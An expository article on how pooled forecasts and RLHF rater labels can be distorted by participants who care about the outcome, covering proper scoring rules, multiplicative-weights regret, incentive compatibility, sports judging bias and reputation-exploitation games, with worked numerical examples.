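# Experts who seek influence on outcomes rather than reputation for accuracy

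## Pooling reports from experts and raters

Many organisations form a judgement by combining reports from several people. Poll aggregators average the figures of different pollsters and give more weight to those with a good record. Companies that train language models ask many people to rate the models' answers, then train on the combined ratings. In both cases each participant submits a number, a label or a ranking, and the system combines these reports into a decision, which may be a published probability, a training label or, in the end, the behaviour of a trained model.

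Some participants want high standing in the system because it brings money or prestige. Others want to move the decision closer to what they prefer. People call both of these "influence", which makes them easy to confuse. Researchers have proved that certain pooling rules make honesty the best policy for participants who want standing, but any claim about those who want to move the decision needs a separate argument. The proofs come from a branch of online learning called prediction with expert advice. Much of the recent interest comes from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's comparisons or ratings of its outputs.

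### Prediction with expert advice

An "expert" here is any source of forecasts, good or bad. The system does not know in advance which experts are good, and it has to find out while it is already making predictions. In the version that Roughgarden and Schrijvers (2017), in *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts*, set out for yes-or-no events, each round goes like this:

1. Each expert forms a private belief b, the probability he gives to the event.
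2. He submits a report r, which may or may not equal b.
3. The system pools the reports into a prediction of its own.
4. The outcome y appears: 1 if the event happened, 0 if it did not. This is the reference signal.
5. The system computes each expert's loss from r and y, and updates his weight.

The classical model had no private belief in it. Experts were simply streams of numbers, and nobody asked whether the numbers were sincere.

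The number that the system stores for an expert is his raw weight, w. His share is w divided by the sum of all the raw weights. A common way to pool is to average the reports by share; some algorithms instead pick one expert at random, with probability equal to his share, and follow him for the round. The usual update is multiplicative:

w′ = w(1 − η · loss)

where η (eta) is a small positive number called the learning rate. A larger η means that the system reacts more sharply to a bad round.

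Take three experts who start with a raw weight of 1 each and report 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2 (invented numbers, own calculation). The pooled probability is 1.7/3, or about 0.567. The event happens, so y = 1. With the quadratic loss (r − y)² and η = 0.4, the update gives:

| Expert | Report | Loss | New raw weight | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.996 | 37.2% |
| B | 0.6 | 0.16 | 0.936 | 35.0% |
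| C | 0.2 | 0.64 | 0.744 | 27.8% |

Every raw weight fell, but A's share rose from a third to 37.2% because the others fell further. If all three gave the same reports again, the pool would now be 0.600. One round changes little, but the factors compound, so after ten rounds like this one A would have about 63% of the weight and C about 3%.

The standard measure of success is regret, the system's total loss minus the total loss of the single expert who did best over the whole run. After the one round above, the pool has lost about 0.188 and A has lost 0.01, so regret is about 0.178. A system can have low regret and still predict badly if all its experts are bad.

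Why should such a simple update keep regret low? The standard proof tracks the total raw weight. In each round the total shrinks by a factor of 1 minus η times the share-weighted average of the experts' losses. In the example that average is 0.27, the factor is 0.892, and the total drops from 3 to 2.676. If the experts with large shares keep losing, the total falls fast. Yet it can never fall below the raw weight of the best expert alone, and his weight has shrunk only as much as his own losses require. Taking logarithms of both facts gives, for K experts, T rounds, losses between 0 and 1 and η no larger than 1/2,

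regret ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT.

(Because the quadratic loss is convex, the pool's loss is never more than the share-weighted average loss. Here the pool's loss is 0.188 and the average is 0.27.) A small η makes the first term large because the system learns slowly, while a large η increases the second term. Setting η = √(ln K / T) balances the two terms and gives a bound of 2√(T ln K).

Gravin, Peres and Sivan (2016), in *Tight Lower Bounds for Multiplicative Weights Algorithmic Families*, established that the worst-case regret of the multiplicative update is exactly √(T ln K / 2). They also proved that varying the learning rate from round to round cannot bring the worst case below two thirds of that. With ten experts, the worst-case regret is about 34 over 1,000 rounds and about 339 over 100,000 rounds (own calculation), so total regret grows but regret per round falls from 0.034 to 0.0034. An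 algorithm whose regret per round goes to zero is said to have "no regret". Regret can be lower for particular losses. Hedge, a close relative of the multiplicative update, multiplies each weight by e to the power −η · loss. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, cite a result that Hedge can achieve regret of order ln K for the quadratic loss, which does not grow with the number of rounds.

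These bounds all compare the system with the experts' reports. If the experts distort their reports, the system may do nearly as well as the best set of reports but much worse than the best expert's real beliefs would have done. A bound on regret is therefore much less useful without some reason to think the reports are honest.

### Scores that make an honest probability the best one

Whether an expert gains by shading depends on the loss function. Dawid and Musio (2014), in *Theory and Applications of Proper Scoring Rules*, treat a score as a penalty and define it as proper if a forecaster minimises his expected penalty by stating his true belief. It is strictly proper if no other statement does as well. (One can just as well speak of rewards and maximise.) The quadratic loss, known in this setting as the Brier score, is strictly proper, and the proof takes two lines. A forecaster with belief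 b who reports r expects a loss of

b(1 − r)² + (1 − b)r² = b − 2br + r²
= b(1 − b) + (r − b)².

The term b(1 − b) is the expected loss from the expert's real uncertainty, and it stays the same whatever he reports. The term (r − b)² is the expected loss that misreporting adds. If he believes 0.6 and reports 0.6, he expects to lose 0.24; if he reports 0.9, he expects to lose 0.33.

Many reasonable-looking scores lack this property. Hao and Duan (2026) give a small example in *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing*. A platform assigns a weight of 1 to anyone whose report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 to anyone off by more than that but at most 0.5, and 0 to everyone else. A worker who believes the event has a 0.6 probability and reports 0.6 is 0.4 away if it happens and 0.6 away if it does not, so his expected weight is 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3. If he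 instead reports 0.8 or more, he gets the full weight whenever the event happens, which doubles his expected weight to 0.6.

The absolute loss |r − y| is a more natural choice, but it also fails. An expert with belief b who reports r has an expected loss of b + r(1 − 2b), which is linear in r, so the best report is always 0 or 1. Roughgarden and Schrijvers consider two equally weighted experts, one with a belief of 0.49 and the other certain that the event will happen. The first reports 0 and the second reports 1, so their reports average 0.5 although their beliefs average about 0.75. The weighted majority algorithm predicts whichever outcome has more weight behind it. With honest experts, its long-run loss is at most about twice that of the best expert. Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that when experts round their reports to 0 or 1 under the absolute loss, the algorithm's loss can reach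 four times the loss of the best expert's true beliefs. The problem matters in practice because FiveThirtyEight, a poll aggregator, rated pollsters mainly by absolute error when they wrote.

Under the multiplicative update, an expert's next raw weight is his current one multiplied by a function of his report and the outcome. Roughgarden and Schrijvers show that honest reporting maximises his expected raw weight if and only if that function is a proper scoring rule (in its reward form). The quadratic loss meets this condition. With η = 0.4 and a raw weight of 1, the forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 expects a new weight of 0.904 if he reports 0.6 and 0.868 if he reports 0.9 (own calculation). A group of experts also cannot raise its total expected raw weight by misreporting together.

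### Online RLHF

RLHF starts from a language model that already writes passable answers. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the textbook version, in which developers first fine-tune the model on examples of good responses. The model then writes several responses to each prompt, and people rank or compare them. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict which response people prefer. The developers then train the language model to produce responses that the reward model scores highly, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

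In production this is seldom a single pass, as the same textbook notes; developers keep updating the preference data and the reward models. The online form of the procedure makes the repetition explicit. *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes it formally for a single source of preferences, and with several raters a round looks like this:

1. The system draws prompts, and the current model writes a pair of responses to each.
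2. Raters compare the two responses in each pair.
3. The system pools their comparisons into one label per pair and adds it to the data.
4. The developers update the model on the enlarged data.
5. The updated model writes the responses for the next round.

Some methods skip the reward model in step 4. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) adjusts the language model itself to make the preferred response more likely relative to the other one. According to *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (2025), iterative training of this general kind has worked well in Anthropic's Claude and Meta's LLaMA models.

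A rater who cares how the model behaves can influence it through their reports, whereas an expert forecaster's report has no effect on whether it rains. The rater's report goes into the label, the label changes the model, and the changed model produces the responses that all the raters will judge next.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, nevertheless treat the loop as a problem of learning from expert advice. For each pair of responses, each rater reports the probability that the first is better. The system averages these probabilities, weighted by each rater's share, and trains on the average with DPO. It then deploys the model, learns from customers' experience which response they really preferred, and uses that to update the raters' weights. Hao and Duan propose this last step because, they say, the usual practice is to give every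 rater the same weight throughout.

### What a rater's report can mean

Unlike a forecaster's probability of 0.8, a rater's verdict that response A is better than response B can mean more than one thing, and whether anyone can score it for accuracy depends on which meaning it has.

A rater may report a belief about a fact, a forecast of what users will prefer, or his own preference for how the model should behave. Hao and Duan's 2026 paper covers only beliefs about facts, such as whether a given road is congested between 5:20 and 5:40 in the afternoon. The platform can check these afterwards, for instance against detectors buried in the road surface. Their 2024 paper has to treat reports as forecasts. It uses the word "preferences", but in its mathematics a preference is a rater's probability for what customers will turn out to like.

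Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, distinguishes three roles that developers can give raters. Raters can extend the developers' own judgement to cases the developers have no time for. They can supply evidence about facts or about what the community thinks. Or they can exercise authority as a representative sample of the public, whose choice counts because of who they are. The wording of the question influences what kind of answer raters give. Asking whether an output is true, given what the rater knows, invites a belief. Asking whether most people would find it offensive invites a forecast of other people's views, and asking whether the system should be able to produce it invites a decision.

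Projects differ on this and often leave it vague. Coyne quotes the OpenAI team behind InstructGPT, an early model trained with RLHF, as saying they were aligning it to their own preferences. The team counted it against prospective raters if they agreed with the researchers less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

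Reports of facts and forecasts of users' choices can be checked against a reference signal, at least in principle, but a rater's report of his own preference cannot. If he says he likes short answers, no later event can show that he was mistaken. A system that scores him anyway is measuring how well he agrees with somebody else, and he will learn to report that person's taste instead of his own.

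Reports can also mislead when raters are not being strategic. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that raters often answer without holding any stable view. When they removed the least consistent raters from their data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. Dandekar (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, found in a study with human participants that people's beliefs about a system's abilities significantly change which behaviour they say they prefer. The theory of truthful reporting has to assume that raters have a settled belief or preference to report, which is an idealisation for value-laden questions.

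### Incentive compatibility depends on the utility

A mechanism is incentive-compatible if truthful reporting is a participant's best choice, given a stated utility. For forecasts, write u(r, s, y) for the utility that a participant gets when he reports r, the others report s and the outcome is y. The mechanism is incentive-compatible if, for every belief b, every alternative report r and every s,

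E[u(b, s, y)] ≥ E[u(r, s, y)]

where he computes the expectation with his own belief, so that y = 1 with probability b. When the report states a preference, the truthful report is his true preference and the rest is the same.

u depends on both the mechanism and an assumption about what the participant wants, so the same mechanism can be incentive-compatible under one assumption but not under another. For example, Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that the multiplicative update with quadratic loss is incentive-compatible for experts who want a high raw weight, but Freeman and colleagues show that an expert who wants a high share of the total weight can gain by misreporting.

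Television weather forecasters are known to overstate small chances of rain, announcing something like 25% when they believe 5%. Hao and Duan cite this "wet bias" as an attempt to influence a pooled forecast. Roughgarden and Schrijvers give a simpler reason, which is that people dislike unexpected rain. A Brier score would make such a forecaster honest if he cared only about his score, but he also cares about his viewers, which the theorem does not account for.

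Most truthfulness guarantees for expert advice assume that participants want their advice to be given more weight. This assumption fits a pollster whose income depends on his rating, but it may not fit a rater who wants a model to be more or less cautious. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) assumes instead that raters care about the final trained model, and describes this as more realistic. What happens when such participants report to a system that rewards accuracy? If honesty is no longer their best choice, can it be restored by payments tied to the effect of each report, pooling rules under which exaggeration gains nothing, or a budget on the influence each person may use over time?

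## What participants may want: weight, share or the decision itself

Theorems about honest experts differ mainly in what they assume an expert wants. Write w′ for his raw weight after the round, W′ for the sum of everyone's raw weights, d for the aggregate decision and θ (theta) for his ideal point, the decision he would choose if he decided alone. His utility may then be:

- his raw weight: E[w′]
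- his share: E[w′ / W′]
- closeness of the decision to his ideal point: −(d − θ)²

(The square in the last line is a convenience. Any utility that falls as d moves away from θ would do.)

Roughgarden and Schrijvers work with raw weight, while Freeman and colleagues work with share, arguing that reputation is relative. If the system doubled everyone's raw weight, each expert would have the same effect on the pooled prediction as before, so nobody should be happier. This seems right for most real forecasters. The Good Judgment Project, a team in a forecasting contest run by a US intelligence research agency, gave its top 2% the title of "Superforecaster" and perks such as paid conference travel, so these rewards depended on how forecasters ranked against each other.

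Freeman and colleagues describe their experts as wanting influence over the system's predictions. In the mathematics, though, each expert maximises the probability of being picked in the next round and is indifferent to what the system then predicts. Only the last utility in the list depends on the decision.

### One belief, three best reports

An example from Freeman and colleagues separates raw weight from share, and with numbers filled in it separates both from the decision. Three experts start with a raw weight of 1 each. The system uses the quadratic loss, which is proper, and the usual multiplicative update with η = 0.5. Two of the experts report 0. The other one believes that the event has a probability of 0.5. This is what he can expect from three possible reports (own calculation):

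| His report | Expected raw weight | Expected share | Pooled probability this round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.500 | 0.8750 | 38.551% | 0.167 |
| 0.533 | 0.8745 | 38.568% | 0.178 |
| 1.000 | 0.7500 | 35.000% | 0.333 |

If he wants to maximize his raw weight, he should report 0.5, as the theory of proper scoring rules predicts. If he wants to maximize his share of the total weight, he should report about 0.533. If he wants the published probability as close as possible to 0.5, he should report 1.

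Wanting a larger share leads him to report a higher probability than he believes, because a little extra raw weight adds more to his share when the others have less. If the event happens, the two others lose half their raw weight, and an honest report leaves him with 0.875 out of 1.875, or 46.7%. If it does not happen, they lose nothing, and he has 0.875 out of 2.875, or 30.4%. He therefore gives up some raw weight if the event does not happen in order to have more if it does.

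The size of the distortion follows from a short calculation. If the others hold a total raw weight of O, his share is w′/(w′ + O), and a small increase in w′ raises it at the rate m = O/(w′ + O)². Call this rate m₁ if the event happens and m₀ if it does not. Setting the derivative of his expected share to zero gives, for a belief b,

r = b·m₁ / (b·m₁ + (1 − b)·m₀).

So he reports as though he had scaled the probability of each outcome by what raw weight is worth in that outcome. Here m₁ is about 0.280 and m₀ about 0.245, so he reports 0.533. When the two rates are equal, the formula gives r = b and he reports honestly.

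The gain in this example is under 0.02 percentage points of share, too little to matter to most people. It can be larger. If the number of other experts reporting 0 rises from two to nine, the best report is about 0.62. But η = 0.5 is a very high learning rate. At 0.048, the rate given by the formula √(ln K / T) for ten experts over 1,000 rounds, the best report falls to about 0.51 (own calculations). The counterexample therefore disproves the theorem but does not imply much lying in a system that learns slowly.

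Freeman and colleagues fix this problem by updating the shares directly. They multiply each expert's share by 1 − ηd, where d is the expert's loss minus the share-weighted average loss, so the new share is linear in the expert's own loss. This guarantees truthfulness for experts who look one round ahead. For experts who plan further, they offer another truthful algorithm, ELF-X, and show in simulations that its regret per round diminishes.

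Neither algorithm helps with the last row of the table. The system publishes its pooled probability before it updates anything, so no update, however well designed, can undo what a report of 1 has already done to the average. Changing the update only changes what the expert pays for it in later standing, and whether that price deters him depends on how much he cares about later rounds. (If the system follows one randomly picked expert instead of averaging, he has no reason to overshoot in the current round, because his report either becomes the decision or has no effect.)

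This expert has no ulterior interest, since his ideal point is his honest belief. He thinks the other two are wrong and wants the public to see the right number, so he exaggerates to offset the effect of averaging his report with theirs. A participant who seeks to influence the outcome can therefore be entirely public-spirited.

### Which utility fits the people who rate AI systems?

What participants want depends a good deal on who they are. *Users as Annotators* (Cai and Li, 2025) contrasts full-time annotators employed by large developers with ordinary users. Developers can monitor the annotators, for instance by slipping in questions with known answers or by asking the same question twice. They also collect judgements from ordinary users. ChatGPT, for example, occasionally shows a user two responses to a query and asks them to pick one.

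A hired annotator presumably wants to stay hired. If the developer keeps or drops him according to how often he matches its own labels, he is much like a weight-seeking expert whose weight can only be 1 or 0, except that he is scored against somebody's opinion rather than an event. Meeting a threshold like the InstructGPT team's 75% agreement may take very little dishonesty. Someone who honestly agrees on 70% of items can reach 75% by giving the expected answer on one in six of the items where he disagrees, provided he can guess which those are (own calculation). Those answers move the model away from his own view and towards the developer's.

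Users have the opposite incentives. They will live with the model, so they have a stake in how it behaves, and no supervisor drops them for a careless click. Carelessness is what Cai and Li set out to measure. In their model, a user picks response A with probability

1/2 + α(p − 1/2),

where p is the proportion of the whole population that would prefer A, and α is the user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who flips a coin to 1 for someone who judges as the population does. They draw the two responses from two different language models, one stronger than the other. If 70% of people would prefer the stronger model's response, a fully attentive user should pick it 70% of the time and a half-attentive one 60%. The developer can estimate α from these frequencies and train only on labels from attentive users.

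The formula does not account for users with an agenda. A user who wants language models to be brief might always pick the shorter response. If the stronger model is the terser one, he will look highly attentive and the filter will keep him, but if it is the wordier one, he will seem to be choosing at random and the filter will remove him, although he read every word. It is unclear how many users do this. One click among a huge number hardly changes a model, so a single user gains almost nothing by trying to steer it, though trying also takes almost no effort.

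Some raters want nothing in particular because they have no settled opinion. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on survey research going back to Converse's 1964 work, which found that people who were asked the same question months apart gave more or less random answers on several political issues. They distinguish these empty answers from preferences that people construct on the spot from whatever is salient, which carry some information. They also describe raters who hold firm views but interpret the question differently. If one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative and another takes it to mean emotionally supportive, their disagreement looks like a conflict of values but comes from a badly specified question.

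When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters, mean ratings shifted by 13.2 points on a 100-point scale, so inconsistency is a large problem for anyone who wants to know what raters think. But such a filter could backfire as a defence against manipulation, because a person determined to push a model in one direction will answer more consistently than almost anyone. He will pass the filter, and his share of the remaining data will rise.

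### Do raters steer on purpose?

The usual examples of strategic reporting are weaker on this point than they look.

A rater who thinks the right score is 7, and wants the average to be close to it, can gain by giving a 10. If four others give a 6, an honest 7 makes the average 6.2, while a 10 makes it 6.8. But finding many 0s and 10s in real data would not show that raters exaggerate for this reason, because the absolute loss also drives weight-seeking experts to the ends of the scale, and some people use a ten-point scale as if it were a yes-or-no question.

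The "wet bias" of television weather forecasters is a documented habit. A forecaster who announces 25% when he believes 5% raises his expected quadratic loss from 0.0475 to 0.0875 (own calculation), so he is clearly not trying to get a good score. He may not be trying to influence a pooled forecast either, which is the motive Hao and Duan suppose. If Roughgarden and Schrijvers are right about his viewers, he wants to please them, and his forecast reaches them directly without being pooled.

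Hao and Duan also point to workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, who answer screening questions falsely, claiming demographic traits, experience or devices they do not have. This comes closer to the case in question, because the workers are paid and misreport deliberately. But they lie about themselves, not about the items they rate, and they gain access to better-paid work. If this is influence-seeking, the workers are seeking weight.

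None of this evidence shows that hired RLHF raters steer a model on purpose. The paper *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* assumes that raters care about the trained model. This is a reasonable assumption about people with strong views on, say, what a model should refuse to do, but the evidence above doesn't establish it.

### Judges with a reputation and a favourite

Winter sports offer better evidence, because their judges have careers to protect and often have a compatriot in the competition. Zitzewitz (2006), in *Nationalism in Winter Sports Judging and Its Lessons for Organizational Decision Making*, compared the scores judges gave athletes from their own country with those the other judges gave. Judges favoured their compatriots, and they appeared to adjust how much according to the stakes, the scrutiny an event received and how subjective the scored element was.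 Unconscious bias would not obviously vary in this way.

*How ski jumping gets Olympic judging right* (Zitzewitz, 2014) explains that ski jumping's international federation chooses the sport's Olympic judges and picks the least biased, while in figure skating the national federations choose and pick the most biased. Judges who want to be selected for the Olympics therefore have a reason to look fair in ski jumping and loyal to their country in figure skating.

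Their behaviour fits these incentives. Ski jumping judges show less nationalism in lower-level competitions, apparently to protect their chance of judging at the Olympics. Skating judges are more biased in lesser contests, and Zitzewitz suggests that pressure from their federations may make them more biased than they would like to be. The ski jumping pattern is a little worrying for anyone who hopes to keep experts honest through reputation, because a judge can gain influence by behaving well in minor events and then use it to favour a compatriot at the Olympics, where the decisions matter most.

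Zitzewitz also looked at how the other judges reacted when an athlete had a compatriot on the panel. In ski jumping, the other four lowered their scores very slightly, which left the athlete no better or worse off. In figure skating, the other judges raised their scores too, compared with events where the skater's country had no judge. He takes this as evidence of vote trading, and finds that most of the benefit of a compatriot judge came from it. Skaters even gained from having compatriots on the panels of other events. Both sports discard extreme scores, too aggressively in his analysis. This may have contributed to the vote trading in skating, because a judge whose outlying score won't count needs support from other judges.

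After a judging scandal in 2002, the International Skating Union stopped revealing which judge had given which score and began dropping three of the twelve scores at random. One argument for secrecy was that a judge who has promised a vote can break the promise if nobody can check. Zitzewitz found that biases instead grew by about 20% after the change. Although hiding the scores made corrupt deals harder to enforce, it also protected biased judges from outsiders who might have noticed their bias.

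Later studies offer stronger evidence that judges favour compatriots than that their colleagues correct for it. An article in Science Norway reports that Russian ski jumping judges gave compatriots about 0.22 style points more than they otherwise would have. The standard deviation of scores for a single jump is only 0.3. A study of about 15,000 jumps in the *Scandinavian Journal of Economics* also found higher scores for compatriots, with a larger bias among judges from more corrupt countries, according to the abstract reproduced in *Ski Jumping Judging Bias* (Rick Mc, 2022). But it found no significant difference in the scores that other judges gave to jumpers with a compatriot on the panel. Perhaps the correction that Zitzewitz saw faded, or was never general.

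Intentions are hard to infer even in sports judging. Braeunig (2025), in *National bias in international sports judging*, reviewed the literature and concluded that vote trading is deliberate, while other forms of favouritism may arise without intent. Some judges also mark down their compatriots' rivals, as one would expect from someone who cares about the ranking, but Braeunig does not treat this as proof of intent.

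We cannot estimate how common steering is among raters from the sports evidence, because a skating judge can see his score decide a medal, while a rater who labels a few thousand responses for a language model usually cannot see any such effect. But the evidence makes it unlikely that people divide into those who want standing and those who want results. The same judge wants both, and the rules of his sport affect which motive is stronger.

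### Raters as evidence and raters as authorities

According to Coyne, whether a rater is wrong to want to change the decision depends on why the developer is asking him.

Suppose the developer consults raters for evidence, for example about whether an answer is true. A rater who distorts his reports to get a result he likes corrupts that evidence. The developer may reasonably exclude raters who lack relevant expertise and give more weight to those with a good record.

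If the raters have authority, their choice gives the developer a reason to act even when the developer disagrees. Coyne compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Legislators are supposed to want particular outcomes, and voting for them is not manipulation. This becomes a problem only when some members can get more influence than they are due by overstating what they want, because the result then depends on who is willing to exaggerate. It would also make no sense to reweight the raters by their agreement with a reference answer, since that would give extra votes to whoever agreed with the answer's author.

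The same quality check can therefore be sensible or absurd, depending on the raters' role. Agreement is a good sign if raters are all trying to establish the same fact. But a representative sample of a divided public ought to disagree, and a developer who removes the dissenters changes whose views count. Coyne takes testing against the developer's own labels as a sign that raters are there only to extend the developer's judgement. In that role their own preferences have no standing, and the developer can overrule them whenever it likes.

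Coyne thinks that people hired to label data acquire authority only if they are a random or representative selection of the population, and probably only if the developer consents, at least implicitly, to be bound by them. Developers choose the raters, write the questions and fix the pooling rule, so one might object that any authority the raters have comes from the developer. He replies that governments also create independent agencies and then refrain from controlling them. That seems fair up to a point, but the test of such an arrangement is whether the developer abides by results it dislikes.

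A single project can use raters in more than one role, and Coyne recommends dividing the questions by role instead of sending them all through the same process. People chosen for their knowledge could judge whether an answer is factually correct, and a representative panel could judge whether a system should be allowed to give it. The developer can score the experts against the facts, at least when the facts become known. It has no similar standard for scoring the panel, so if panel members have reason to exaggerate, the developer has to address that through how it pools their answers or what it charges them for changing the result.

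## Why rewarding accuracy does not stop a participant with a stake

With quadratic losses, we can use simple algebra to calculate how far a participant will distort his report if he cares about the decision as well as his score.

### The best report in a single round

(The formulas and numbers under this heading are own calculations.) Let s be the participant's share, b his belief, θ his ideal point and m the weighted average of everyone else's reports. If he reports r, the decision is

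d = s·r + (1 − s)·m.

Misreporting adds (r − b)² to his expected quadratic loss. Let c be the value he places on accuracy, whether for pay or for later standing, relative to the value he places on the decision. He then chooses r to minimise

c(r − b)² + (d − θ)².

Write A for the decision that would result if he reported truthfully, so A = s·b + (1 − s)·m. If he exaggerates by x, his report is b + x and the decision is A + s·x. Setting the derivative with respect to x to zero gives c·x + s(A + s·x − θ) = 0, and therefore

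x = s(θ − A) / (s² + c).

If he has any share at all, x is zero only when A equals θ, which means honesty already produces the decision he wants.

Suppose he holds a fifth of the weight, he and the others all believe 0.5, and he would like the decision to be 1:

| Value of accuracy, c | His report | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.510 | 0.502 |
| 1 | 0.596 | 0.519 |
| 0.3 | 0.794 | 0.559 |
| 0.16 or less | 1 | 0.600 |

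Increasing c makes the lie smaller but never removes it. Near the truth, the expected loss in score grows with the square of the lie, while the benefit grows in proportion to it. At c = 1, an expert who raises his report from 0.50 to 0.51 loses 0.0001 and gains about 0.0020. Every smooth proper score has this weakness, because the expected score is highest at the truth and must therefore be flat there.

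A system could accept a small distortion and pay enough to keep it small. In the example, holding the exaggeration to 0.01 takes a c of about 10. But c is a ratio, and the system controls only half of it. If the participant's stake in the decision becomes ten times larger, the reward for accuracy has to become ten times larger as well, and he has no reason to tell anyone how large his stake is. (Craig Boutilier's compensation rules instead pay the participant so as to cancel his stake.)

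The damage is smaller when each rater has little weight or when the scale is coarse. A rater with 1% of the weight and c = 1 exaggerates by only 0.005, whereas without any reward for accuracy he would report 1. So even a modest reward greatly reduces exaggeration in a large pool, as long as nobody's stake is very large. If reports must be multiples of 0.1, he has to choose between 0.5 and 0.6, and he stays at 0.5 whenever the formula gives an exaggeration below 0.05. At c = 10 he then reports honestly, although the coarse scale makes everybody's reports less informative.

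The formula also applies to a public-spirited forecaster who only wants the published number to match his own belief. For him θ = b, so he exaggerates by s(1 − s)(b − m)/(s² + c) and reports honestly only if the others already agree with him on average.

When several participants have stakes, their distortions interact. Suppose two people have half the weight each, both believe 0.5, and both have c = 1, but one wants a decision of 1 and the other a decision of 0. If only one of them exaggerated, he would do so by 0.20. When both do, each exaggerates by 0.25 to offset the other, so they report 0.75 and 0.25. The decision is 0.5, the same as if both had been honest, but both get worse scores. If they had wanted the same decision, neither would have offset the other's exaggeration.

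### Earning weight in small matters and spending it in large ones

So far c has been fixed, but some decisions matter much more than others. A participant who knows which decisions matter most can report accurately when the stakes are low, then use the weight he has earned to influence the outcome when they are high.

Under multiplicative weights, a participant can gain influence through accuracy and lose little of it by lying once. Suppose five participants start with equal weight and the learning rate is 0.1. In ordinary rounds, one of them has an average loss of 0.15 and the others have 0.25. After a hundred such rounds, his share has grown from 20% to about 41%. Then comes a decision he cares about, with c = 0.1. Everyone believes 0.5, but he reports 1. This moves the decision to about 0.70, compared with 0.60 if he still had his original share. The lie leaves his expected raw weight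 about 2.6% lower than honesty would have, and he makes that up in roughly three more ordinary rounds (own calculations). A low learning rate keeps share-seeking experts nearly honest, but it also reduces the weight they lose from a single lie.

The classic treatment of this behaviour is Sobel's *A Theory of Credibility* (1985). One agent must decide whether to trust another whose motives are uncertain, and can judge his reliability only by his actions. The second agent therefore benefits from building a reputation by providing accurate and valuable information. If his interests are opposed to the first agent's, he may also benefit from exploiting that reputation later. An enemy has reason to behave like a friend for a while, so a good record is weaker evidence of good intentions than it appears to be.

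In *An experiment on deception, reputation and trust*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2020) analysed a game modelled on Sobel's. A sender sees whether the state of the world is 0 or 1 and sends a message about it to a receiver, who then picks a number between 0 and 1. The receiver's loss is the square of the distance between his number and the state, so his best choice is the probability he assigns to the state being 1. The game has twenty periods, and the fifth counts five times as much as any other. After each period, the receiver learns whether the message was true. One sender in five is benevolent and always tells the truth. The rest are malevolent and want the receiver's number to be as far from the truth as possible.

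If every malevolent sender told the truth for four periods and lied in the fifth, the plan would fail. Receivers would know that four out of five senders were about to lie, and would mostly believe the opposite of the message. The early truthful messages would also have been wasted, since receivers would have believed them all. A malevolent sender would do better to lie in the first period, when nobody expected it. But if they all lied in the first period, anyone who waited would pass for benevolent and could deceive the receiver completely when it counted. The equilibrium is therefore a mixture, in which a malevolent sender gains equally from telling his first lie in any of the first five periods:

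| Period | Chance that a malevolent sender who has not yet lied lies now | Receiver's probability that the message is false |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 39% |
| 2 | 46% | 31% |
| 3 | 39% | 20% |
| 4 | 20% | 8% |
| 5 (counts five times) | 100% | 35% |

Over these five periods, a malevolent sender expects about 2.38 points whether he lies at once or waits until the fifth period (own calculation). The receiver trusts him more after each true message, then becomes suspicious again when the important period arrives. In this equilibrium, about 14% of malevolent senders tell the truth four times and then lie.

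In the laboratory the figure was about 28%. Receivers trusted a clean record too much in the fifth period, and senders who used the tactic earned more than those who did not, which should not happen in equilibrium. Ettinger and Jehiel suggest that about three quarters of the players reasoned coarsely. A coarse receiver knows malevolent senders lie half the time overall and assumes the same rate in every period. After four true messages, he puts the chance of a lie at 10%, but the equilibrium value is 35%.

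An accuracy-weighted pool resembles this coarse receiver. It gives a good record the same weight whatever was at stake when the participant earned it, and it has no step for treating participants with more suspicion before an important decision. Ski jumping's way of choosing Olympic judges may have the same weakness.

The experiment provides only limited evidence about timing. Ettinger and Jehiel (2016) explain in an earlier version of the work, *An Experiment on Deception, Reputation and Trust*, that the baseline treatment forced human senders to lie about half the time, so subjects chose when to lie but not how often. Removing that constraint made little difference. But when the game ended right after the important period, the share of senders who used the tactic fell to 5%, although in theory it should have stayed the same. Ettinger and Jehiel have no firm explanation. Perhaps people don't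 think of saving up trust unless the relationship seems likely to continue.

One response is to give newcomers unimportant work and promote them as they prove reliable. Atakan, Koçkesen and Kubilay (2020), in *Starting small to communicate*, analysed a related game in which an adviser is honest and the person he advises may be biased. If the possible bias is large, the best equilibrium for both has stakes that start small and grow. A biased decision-maker then behaves well early on, at least some of the time, because larger decisions lie ahead. This keeps the two communicating, but it doesn't remove biased decision-makers, and no later decision gives them a reason to behave well in the last and largest one. A better defence is to hide which rounds matter, if the system can. A participant then has to either lie often, which reduces his weight, or lie at random.

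### What the regret bound still guarantees

Accuracy weighting is still useful. The proof of the regret bound uses only losses and weights, so the bound holds whatever the participants want, even if they conspire. If only one of ten participants reports honestly over 1,000 rounds and has an average loss of 0.15, the worst-case regret is 0.034 per round, so the pool's average loss is at most about 0.184, whatever the other nine do (own calculation).

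Rewarding accuracy also works well against anyone who tries to push the forecast in every round. Suppose the five participants from the earlier example start again with equal weight, and one always reports 1 when the true probability is 0.5, while the others report 0.5. After a hundred rounds, his share of the weight will typically have fallen from 20% to below 2% (own calculation). A clever manipulator therefore lies rarely, because persistent lying would lose him most of his weight.

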